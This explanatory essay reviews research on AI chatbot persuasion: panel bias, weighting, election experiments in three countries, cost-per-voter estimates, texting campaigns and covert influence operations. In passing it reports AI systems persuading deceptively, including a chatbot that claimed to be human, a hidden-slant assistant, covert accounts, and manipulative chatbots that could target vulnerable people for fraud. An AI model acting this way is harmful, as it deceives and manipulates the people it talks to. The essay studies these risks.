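In the US election experiment, the panel's skew probably made an effect look too small. Lin and colleagues had each AI encourage its candidate's supporters to vote and discourage the other candidate's supporters. Among Harris supporters, those who talked with the pro-Harris AI ended 2.1 points higher on a 0–100 scale of how likely they were to vote than those who talked with the pro-Trump AI. In an exploratory analysis, the difference was 5.2 points among those who started below 100 and 0.5 points among those who started at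 100 and so could not go higher.

These figures imply that about 65% of the Harris supporters started at 100. If only 40% of Harris supporters in the whole electorate were that certain, the average effect would be

$$0.6 \times 5.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 3.3 \text{ points}.$$

A panel of committed voters is a poor place to measure whether an AI can affect turnout.

### The case that panels are good enough

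Political scientists have tested panels by running the same survey experiment on a national sample and on a convenience sample, which is made up of whoever is easy to recruit. *The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) reports 20 such comparisons, with a correlation of 0.75 between the effects on MTurk workers and those in the national samples.

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, compared 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses in total and also found that panels and national samples agreed closely. The two could agree because everyone responds alike, or because the differences in how people respond are unrelated to who joins a panel. The study mostly found similar effects across subgroups. If effects barely vary between people, the formula gives almost no bias,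 however unrepresentative the sample is.

One of the three also used MTurk to repeat 12 published experiments on topics such as gun control, immigration and the death penalty. Across 40 pairs of effects, the original and repeated results had a correlation of 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were statistically significant in the original studies, 18 were significant again, all in the same direction.

For three of these experiments, he also ran a new national sample. Its ten effects had a correlation of 0.96 with those from MTurk and 0.85 with those from the original national sample. With so few estimates, the difference may be due to chance, but the MTurk results matched the new national sample's at least as well as the original national sample's did.

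The three sets of replications shouldn't be counted as 59 independent tests, because they involved the same researchers and some of the experiments probably overlap.

A high correlation is good evidence that panels rank treatments correctly, but weaker evidence that they get the size of each effect right, and this limitation matters for AI persuasion. The correlation measures whether the experiments with larger effects in one sample also have larger effects in the other, so it would still be 1 if every effect were exactly half as large on MTurk.

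### Why a conversation might be different

In a less reassuring comparison, Yanna Krupnikov and Adam Seth Levine reported in 2014 that effects on MTurk and in a sample from the polling company YouGov had a correlation of only 0.41. As the formula predicts, the samples agreed less well when the researchers expected a treatment to affect some groups more than others. It therefore matters whether AI persuasion affects some groups more than others.

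The effect of a conversation with a chatbot may depend more on who takes part than the effect of a fixed text does. Most of the replicated experiments gave everyone in a group the same short text to read, but in a conversation, what participants say affects what they hear. Someone who asks probing questions may get better evidence than someone who types "ok" and waits for the next message. People who write easily and enjoy a debate may therefore receive a stronger treatment, and they are probably more common on a panel. But a chatbot can also adapt to a reluctant participant, which a fixed text can't do, and this might make its effects more even across participants.

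People's views about AI are another possible source of variation. Their trust in chatbots could well affect how they respond to one that argues for free trade, though it couldn't have affected how they responded to a written paragraph about free trade in 2015. If the consent form mentions a conversation with an AI, the study may also lose the people who trust AI least.

In 2015, Jesse Chandler and colleagues warned that experiments can produce smaller effects when participants have taken part in them before. People who have already argued with several research chatbots may also recognise another one quickly, which could bias the result in either direction.

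### Three elections

The experiments by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, used similar procedures in three countries. Participants rated their preference between two leading candidates from 0 to 100, named an issue that mattered to them (half of the Americans named a personal quality instead) and talked with an AI that argued for one of the candidates. They then rated their preference again.

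| Election | Difference between the groups that met opposing AIs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2.9 points | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada, 2025 | 10.0 points | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Poland, 2025 | 9.9 points | 6.7 to 13.2 |

These figures compare people who talked with an AI supporting one candidate with people who talked with an AI supporting the other. If both AIs were equally persuasive, the effect of each relative to a neutral conversation would be half as large, or about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 in the other countries. The 9.4-point average in the study of 19 models is relative to a neutral control group, so comparing it directly with these figures makes these effects look larger than they are.

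The effect in Canada was more than three times what a forecast based on the American result would have predicted. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Donald Trump, and to a lesser extent Kamala Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The gap therefore doesn't mean that Canadians are easier to persuade. The topic also mattered within the United States. In Massachusetts, the same team tested an AI on a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 people who started without a strong view, those who talked with an AI in favour of the measure ended 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked with one against it.

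That comparison did not include people with extreme views about psychedelics, so 22.7 and 2.9 aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is so large that the topic is a likelier explanation than differences between the participants. Researchers generalising from one election to another should probably consider how well known the candidates are before the age profile of Prolific's participants.

Within each experiment, however, some people responded more than others. Lin and colleagues looked for these differences with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. In Canada, the most important characteristic was trust in AI, and effects were larger among people who trusted it more. In Poland, it was age, and effects were smaller among older people. The researchers add in the peer review file, *Persuading Voters using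 Human-AI Dialogues*, that effects were consistently smaller among politically involved people but remained significant for them and for people with low trust in AI. Gender, education and race made no detectable difference.

The researchers carried out these analyses after seeing the results and label them exploratory. The analyses also can't show that distrust itself protects people, because those who distrust AI may be more sceptical in general and might have resisted a human persuader just as well.

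The effect on distrustful people might be smaller outside the experiment. The paper's supplement shows that the researchers told American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and that the dialogue was meant to show how humans and AI interact. This may have reassured some people who would normally be suspicious of a chatbot that talks about elections. Nature Asia (2025), which carried the journal's press release, gave a different account, saying that participants were aware that the AI would try to persuade them.

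Too many people who trust AI in a panel would make the measured effect too large, and too many people involved in politics would make it too small. The size of each bias and their sum are unknown, because calculating them would require each group's share of the electorate and the effect on each group.

### A stable lead can hide an unstable effect

In the contest between AI and expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues divided participants by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping subgroups, and the AI's lead was statistically significant in 45 of them, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This is strong evidence that AI is the better persuader for most kinds of people on the panel, but much weaker evidence of how far AI would move the public. The lead is the difference between two effects, and both could be larger or smaller among the public while the lead stayed the same.

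In the invented example below, people who are less involved in politics are easier to persuade, whoever does the persuading. The panel, unlike the electorate, consists mostly of people who are involved in politics.

| | AI | Human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on people involved in politics | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Effect on other people | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Average for a panel with 80% involved | 10.4 | 4.4 | 6 |
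| Average for an electorate with 40% involved | 13.2 | 7.2 | 6 |

The panel gets the AI's 6-point lead over humans exactly right, but it understates the AI's effect by more than a fifth and the humans' by well over a third. Someone choosing between hiring canvassers and running a chatbot could rely on that lead, but deciding whether chatbots are dangerous enough to regulate requires the AI's full effect of 13.2 points.

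### What quotas and weights can correct

Researchers can make a panel more like the population before or after they collect the data. With quotas, they limit each age, sex or party group to its share of the population. With weights, they accept whoever comes and then count people from under-represented groups more heavily. Each participant's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. In the first example above, people who distrust AI would count $0.6/0.3 = 2$ times each and those who trust it $0.4/0.7 = 0.57$ times. The average effect would then fall from 12 points to the correct 9.

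Some people start a study and don't finish, so Guerdan and colleagues divide each participant's weight by the probability that someone with the same characteristics completes the task. If only half of the older recruits finish, each one who does counts double.

Weighting makes an estimate less precise, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. For weights $w_i$, statisticians often approximate the effective sample size as

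$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}.$$

A panel of 1,000 people with the weights above has an effective size of 700. The loss is much worse when a group is nearly absent. If people over 75 were 1% of the panel and 10% of the population, each would get a weight of ten, and one careless respondent in that group could noticeably change the result. If a group is missing altogether, weighting cannot represent it.

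Weights can correct only for traits that researchers have measured and whose share in the population they know. Researchers usually weight by age, sex and education because the census records them. Weighting by those traits hardly changed the results of the study of 19 models, but this may be because such traits have little effect on persuasion. Lin and colleagues found no sign that gender or education affected it. Trust in AI looks more relevant, but the census doesn't record it.

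Even perfect weights for trust would leave out people who wouldn't spend ten minutes debating a chatbot for money. Suppose that half of the distrustful people in the example would never join such a study, and that the chatbot would move them by only 1 point instead of 5. The true average would then be

$$0.4 \times 15 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 1 = 7.8 \text{ points},$$

while the weighted panel would still give 9. The distrustful people in the panel stand in for those who stayed away, and they are a poor substitute. Lin and colleagues concede in their reply to the referees that people who join panels and choose AI studies may show larger effects than others. Whether the others would talk to a campaign's chatbot at all is a separate question.

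Quotas have the same weakness. A 70-year-old who fills a quota on Prolific is the right age, but she also has an account on a website for paid studies, which most people her age don't. The pollster Langer (2026) reminded a conference of guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research that claims of representativeness "should be avoided" for opt-in samples. In the same guidance, the association calls a margin of sampling error for such samples misleading. The confidence intervals in persuasion experiments are still meaningful because they can reflect chance in the random assignment, but they don't account for any difference between the panel and the public.

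Hartman and Jessee point out in *Generalizing Experimental Results* that comparing convenience samples with national ones can't show whether results hold for people who decline to take part, because even a national sample contains only people who agreed to answer. They examined more than 50 survey experiments by NORC, a research organisation whose panel includes people who were harder to recruit. The resulting paper, *Generalizing toward Nonrespondents*, reports broadly similar effects for eager and reluctant participants.

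This makes it less likely that willingness to answer surveys is a major source of bias. But the reluctant participants did eventually join, and answering a survey is a smaller commitment than arguing with an AI. Researchers could run a similar test on AI persuasion by offering a much larger fee to a random half of the people they invite. If the better-paid group contained more people who dislike AI and showed a smaller effect, the usual panel estimate would be too high. The larger fee might also make people try harder to please the researchers, which a neutral control group would not fully correct.

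### People whom campaigns and fraudsters single out

The average effect on the public may not be the most useful figure, because campaigns and fraudsters choose whom to contact. If a campaign in the first example could identify the 40% of people who trust AI and messaged only them, its effect would be 15 points per conversation. The panel's estimate of 12 points would then be too low, although it is too high for the whole population.

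Undecided people are an obvious target for persuasion, and the psychedelics experiment gives some information about them. Lin and colleagues classed people who rated the measure below 20 as strong opponents, those who rated it above 80 as strong supporters, and those in between as non-extreme.

| Starting view | Comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents | AI in favour against neutral AI | 14.8 points (6.0 to 23.7) |
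| Non-extreme | AI in favour against AI opposed | 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters | AI opposed against neutral AI | −5.6 points (−8.9 to −2.3) |

If the two AIs were equally persuasive for the middle group, each moved it by about 11 points, which is no more than the effect on strong opponents. This result therefore provides no evidence that undecided people are the easiest to persuade. But there were only 99 strong opponents, and they had more room to move.

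We also can't tell how many people in the middle of the scale were undecided. Two of the paper's referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, pointed out in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that a rating of 50 between two candidates could mean equal support, equal dislike or a lack of interest in both. Lin and colleagues classed everyone in the presidential experiment as a Harris or Trump supporter when they analyzed turnout, so those results don't isolate undecided voters either. This matters because a voter who is torn between two candidates may welcome an informative conversation, while one who dislikes politics may not join a panel or read a campaign's messages.

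The smaller effects among older participants in Poland are weak evidence that older people in general are relatively safe, because those participants were well enough, and confident enough online, to complete a paid study. An older person with memory problems who gets a call or message from a convincing stranger has little in common with them. Fraudsters also want money or passwords, and someone with firm political opinions may still fall for a fake bank message.

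These experiments provide almost no evidence about isolated people. Lin and colleagues looked for differences between participants using nearly 20 characteristics, including belief in God and everyday use of AI, but not loneliness. A lonely person might value a friendly chatbot's company and hesitate to disagree with it, or might be wary of strangers. Researchers could easily add a few standard questions about loneliness, although the loneliest people may be missing from the panel.

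A study can estimate the average effect on the public very well and still miss such people. Suppose a chatbot would move a vulnerable 2% of the population by 40 points and everyone else by 10, and that none of the 2% are on the panel. The panel would show an average effect of 10 points, when the true average is 10.6. A reader interested in elections could ignore that difference, but a reader interested in fraud could not, because fraudsters would look for the vulnerable 2%.

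To learn about the people panels may miss, researchers would have to recruit elsewhere, for example through charities, carers or banks that help victims of fraud. They would also have to decide whether it is acceptable to test a manipulative chatbot on people selected because it might harm them. A safer first step would be to interview people whom real fraudsters have already contacted. The interviews could show which characteristics the victims share and whether ordinary panels contain anyone like them, though they wouldn't yield a causal estimate.

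## From a paid conversation to a real campaign

Participants in a persuasion study have agreed to talk before the experiment begins, but few people outside a study would. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) advertised a political chatbot through Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and offered $1 to anyone who talked with it. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 wrote at least two messages. To estimate a campaign's influence on the public from a 12-point effect on people who talk, we need to know how many will talk, who they are and what happens to them afterwards.

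### The steps between contact and influence

A campaign's message has to reach people, and some of them have to reply and stay for the arguments. The arguments have to shift their views, and the shift has to last until it matters. The other side may also reach them in the meantime. The table follows a hypothetical campaign through these steps.

| Step | Invented assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
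| Being reached | The message gets to 100,000 people | 100,000 people |
| Replying | 5% of them answer | 5,000 people |
| Staying | 40% of those stay for the arguments | 2,000 people |
| Being moved | Their opinions shift by 12 points | 0.24 points, averaged over all 100,000 |
| Remaining moved | A third of the shift lasts until the vote | 0.08 points |
| Meeting no opposing message | The other side cancels half of what is left | 0.04 points |

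The average just after the conversations is $0.05 \times 0.40 \times 12 = 0.24$ points. Doubling any of these three numbers doubles the result, so the conclusion depends most on the one that can vary most.

That step is getting people into a conversation. The American texting firm described earlier had about one conversation for every 86 messages, or 1.2%. At that rate, the invented campaign's average effect would be 0.14 points instead of 0.24. But someone who asks her own assistant about a policy is already in a conversation, so the full 12 points could apply to her. Persuasiveness varies much less than the share of people who enter a conversation. In the experiment with 19 language models, the average effect was 9.4 points, and the best combination of model, training and instructions reached 15.9. Across the invented campaign, those effects would average 0.19 and 0.32 points.

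The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes the same argument about online content in general. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

The multiplication also assumes that people who reply to a campaign would move as far as the average study participant. Suppose a tenth of a panel loves political argument and moves by only 3 points, while everyone else moves by 13. A study will correctly report an average of 12. If only the people who love arguing reply to the campaign, its effect is $0.02 \times 3 = 0.06$ points, a quarter of the estimate. If mostly curious, undecided people replied, the estimate would be too low. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that their Prolific participants were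 more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta, which suggests that studies overestimate how far people who reply to a campaign would move.

An average also doesn't show who moved. In the invented campaign, 98,000 people did not move and 2,000 moved 12 points each. A move from 45 to 57 turns an opponent into a supporter, but a move from 20 to 32 does not. The same average shift of 0.24 points could therefore mean many new supporters or almost none.

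The multiplication doesn't capture whether people act. In an exploratory analysis of their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased signatures mainly among people who already did. A campaign can therefore gain signatures, and perhaps votes, from people whose opinions hardly moved, and a calculation that counts only changed opinions would leave them out.

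### What it costs to persuade someone

Chen and colleagues base their framework on a distinction the political scientist John Zaller made in 1992. A voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Survey experiments measure only acceptance, because they guarantee that everyone receives the message.

The researchers first measured acceptance in two experiments on Prolific. In the first, each of the 5,198 participants watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, or chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the same policy. On a five-point scale, the chatbot increased support by 0.36 points and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

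The chatbot claimed to be human in one version and identified itself as an AI in another. The estimated difference in effect between the two was zero, with a margin of about 0.065 scale points, so a difference of up to 18% of the chatbot's effect is possible.

The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements. Across three policies and 5,267 participants, the advertisements did at least as well as the chatbot.

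Chen and colleagues based their cost estimates on the share of people who supported the tuition policy. The chatbot and the video advertisement each raised that share by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points remained after a month. The researchers then asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video advertisement's effect would remain outside a survey. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the 1% figure for the advertisement, which reduced its lasting effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, but assumed that the chatbot would keep all 5 points.

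| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement on YouTube | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through an advert on Meta that offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, with paid participants from Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The paper later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that the range in that version is $48 to $75. A "persuaded voter" here means one additional supporter of a policy, not a vote for a candidate.

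The chatbot's price advantage depends almost entirely on the two assumptions about survival. If advertisements kept 14% of their effect, as the median expert expected, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. They would be cheaper than every chatbot method if they kept more than about 2%. The comparison also depends on the price of a viewing. The researchers used an estimate of $50 per 1,000 viewings from practitioners who had bought advertisements in the 2024 election. Even if only 1% of the effect survived, Google's figures of $2.70 to $8.10 would reduce the cost per persuaded voter from $100 to between $5 and $16.

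Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they were pessimistic about the advertisements and optimistic about the chatbot. There is some reason to treat the two differently, since a person who types replies to a chatbot must be paying some attention, while a person waiting for a YouTube video to start may look away. But that hardly justifies discounting the advertisements by 99% and the chatbot not at all. The estimates are better evidence of what a conversation costs than of whether chatbots are cheaper than advertisements.

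The figures on scale depend less on these assumptions. If the paid Meta advert reached 130 million American adults and worked as well as it did in the test, about 1.1 million people would write at least two messages. With an effect of 5 percentage points, these conversations would persuade 57,000 voters, or 0.04% of the people who saw the advert. The real number could be lower, because people may trust an advert from a university more than one from a campaign.

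At the test's prices, those conversations would cost about $4 million. American campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 election cycle, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. A large campaign could therefore pay for every conversation this method would yield with a small part of its budget, but it would run out of people willing to talk.

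Newer models have made acceptance easier but have not solved this problem. In Chen, Kalla and Le's 2026 benchmark, four models tested on the same tuition policy raised the share of supporters by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. If the lasting effect had grown as much since the earlier study, the chatbot's cost would fall from $48–$74 to about $31–$47. But the chatbot would still attract 73 of 8,253 people, unless better models also drew more people in.

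### How people judge being approached

People may be less willing to reply if they dislike the idea of a machine contacting them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, studied this with 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. They later ran the experiment with three notices about a campaign chatbot.

Participants considered a planned conversation about a political issue that mattered to them, but never had it. The researchers randomly varied whether a human campaigner or an AI chatbot would conduct the conversation, and whether its aim was to inform or to persuade. Participants reported how willing they would be to take part, whether they would avoid future contact from campaigns, and what they thought of the organisation behind the approach. They also judged how acceptable the approach was, how much good it would do, and how far it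 threatened their freedom to hold their own opinion.

An openly persuasive aim led to worse ratings than an informative one on five of the six measures in the US and all six in the UK. An AI partner led to worse ratings than a human on five measures in both countries. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch attribute the first result to reactance. They attribute the second to expectations about who should take part in politics, since a human campaigner may hold real convictions and can be held to account for what she says.

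Willingness to take part, the measure closest to the reply step, is not among the five on which the AI did worse. People disapproved of AI outreach but were not clearly less willing to talk to an AI. Both answers are about an imagined conversation, though, and most people who say they would talk to a campaign's chatbot will never have to spend ten minutes doing so. The Meta test is therefore better evidence about actual replies.

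The disapproval could still matter, because it may affect people who never reply. In the invented campaign, 98,000 people got the message and did not stay for the conversation. If the contact annoyed them enough to move them a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, the average effect would be

$$0.02 \times 12 - 0.98 \times 0.25 \approx 0,$$

and the campaign would have gained nothing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured opinions of the organisation, not of its policy, so we don't know whether such a backlash would occur. A study that interviews only the people who had a conversation could never find it.

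These results apply to campaigns that reveal both their use of AI and their aim. An operator who hides both avoids this reaction as long as nobody finds out.

### Text messages, covert accounts and assistants

Political campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and volunteers have long used texting platforms to hold conversations with voters. Some campaigns now reportedly have an AI hold these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an NPR report from July 2026 and a case study by the company Convos on its work in a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. Convos has an interest in reporting large numbers, so its case study is better evidence that campaigns use the technology than of how well it works.

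Voters who get these texts can usually tell that a campaign sent them, like the participants in the three-notice experiment, who had all heard that a campaign was behind the chat. Whether voters know they are talking to an AI depends on what the campaign tells them. The main difference is that nobody pays voters to continue the conversation.

A texting campaign would also need shorter messages, because few people would read a text as long as the AI's replies in the contest with expert humans. Limiting the AI to the humans' message length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points. The limited AI's result is therefore probably the better guide to a texting campaign, though it doesn't account for voters who stop replying.

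Texting is also the easiest setting for measuring the combined effect of every step from receiving a message to voting. A campaign could text a random half of its list and compare official turnout records for both halves, including everyone who ignored or resented the message. The records would show who voted but not for whom, so a test of persuasion would also need a survey.

Covert accounts are harder to study. Hackenburg and colleagues write that influence operations also reportedly use AI to talk with members of the public, and cite a September 2026 report by Anthropic on misuse of its models. A developer can see what its model wrote for such an operation but usually can't see whether the recipients changed their minds, so reports of this kind are evidence that persuasion was attempted, not that it worked.

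The Reddit experiment comes closest to this setting, but an operator on another forum would have to start the argument. Survey conditions in which an AI poses as a person reproduce only the false identity. Unlike researchers, operators also have to get past platforms' efforts to verify accounts and remove fake ones. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such checks to increase as AI improves.

People start conversations with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT themselves, so getting replies is not a problem. Hundreds of millions of people use these assistants every week, and some ask about politics. On the social network X, users also call on its chatbot, Grok, during public arguments, so people who didn't ask also see its answers.

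Of the experiments, the eight-week test of a chatbot with a hidden slant comes closest to a biased assistant, and the sponsored-books experiment comes closest to an assistant that recommends products. A survey conversation on an assigned policy resembles only the moment when a user asks an assistant about that policy, and even then the user has chosen the question and already knows the assistant. Chen and colleagues think it very likely that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust and feel attached to them, but their experiments involved a single conversation.

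The company that runs an assistant may also have more influence over it than the campaign that researchers have in mind. A campaign chooses what its own chatbot argues for, but the company decides which positions the assistant will argue for at all. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this could give AI suppliers power over both sides of a contest, even if both sides had equal access to the same model.

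### The argument over missing effects

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the experimental results but doubts that AI persuasion will make as much difference as some people fear. He thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them in a conversation, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli finds no sign of large effects in the real world.

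The evidence on attention is fairly strong for campaigns that have to approach people. Fewer than 1 in 100 people who saw the paid Meta advert had a real conversation, and the texting firm's figures suggest a similar rate, though one voter may have received several of its messages. Simon also notes that conversations in the 19-model study were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. If the advantage is 50% and a conversation moves people by 12 points, a message would move them by 8. A message read by 3% of voters would then have the same total effect as a conversation with 2% of them, and most campaigns would probably find it easier to get 3% to read a message than to get 2% to have a conversation.

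The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence, and not only because covert operations try to stay hidden. Even an open campaign with the effect in the invented example would be almost impossible to detect. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$, when individual answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. With the 27-point standard deviation from the three-notice experiment, an average effect of 0.24 points would require

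$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = 16\left(\frac{27}{0.24}\right)^2 \approx 200{,}000$$

people in each group. Asking everyone's opinion beforehand would reduce this number, but the survey would still be far larger than any of the persuasion experiments described here. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has no chance.

People who worry more about AI persuasion respond that chatbots already have the attention that campaigns lack. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had 121 million daily users in March 2025. For assistants, this is a good objection to Simon's argument, because their users have already replied and stayed. But chatbot users are not necessarily paying attention to politics. The eight-week experiment had already reached its participants, and its average effect was still only about 1 percentage point.

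Another reply is that repeated contact may add up. Suppose that someone has a 12-point conversation every month, that each one works as well as the first, and that 40% of the effect survives from one month to the next. The survival rate is about what Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o after a month, and the rest is invented. Just after each conversation, the total effect would approach

$$12 + 4.8 + 1.92 + \dots = \frac{12}{1-0.4} = 20 \text{ points},$$

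and it would fall to 8 before the next one. Twelve points once a month would thus produce a lasting shift. This calculation is probably too generous, since a person who has heard the best arguments in January will learn less from them in February. She may also come to recognise the chatbot's aim.

Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated AI conversations add up, and the test would be difficult. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, ran three experiments over several waves and found that the effect of a short partisan article or video can last up to a week. They also calculated that detecting whether the effects of several exposures add up would take an unrealistic number of respondents. People who get a second exposure have to be compared with people still influenced by the first, so the difference between the groups is small. It is plausible that influence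 accumulates, but there is little direct evidence for or against it.

Finally, a small shift can decide a very close race. If the paid Meta advert reached every voter in a state with 5 million voters, it would persuade about 2,200 of them by Chen and colleagues' calculation. If each of those people switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by 4,400 votes.

But that calculation uses an effect on opinions about college tuition, and the US election experiment suggests that views of well-known candidates are harder to change. The rival campaign could also run its own chatbot, and the two effects might largely cancel out.

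An AI campaign might have a better chance of changing the result of a local election or a ballot measure. Voters know less about these contests, rivals may have no money to respond, and the experiment on the Massachusetts psychedelics ballot measure found much larger effects than the one on the presidential election. Pollsters also survey these contests less often, so an AI campaign that decided one could easily go unnoticed.
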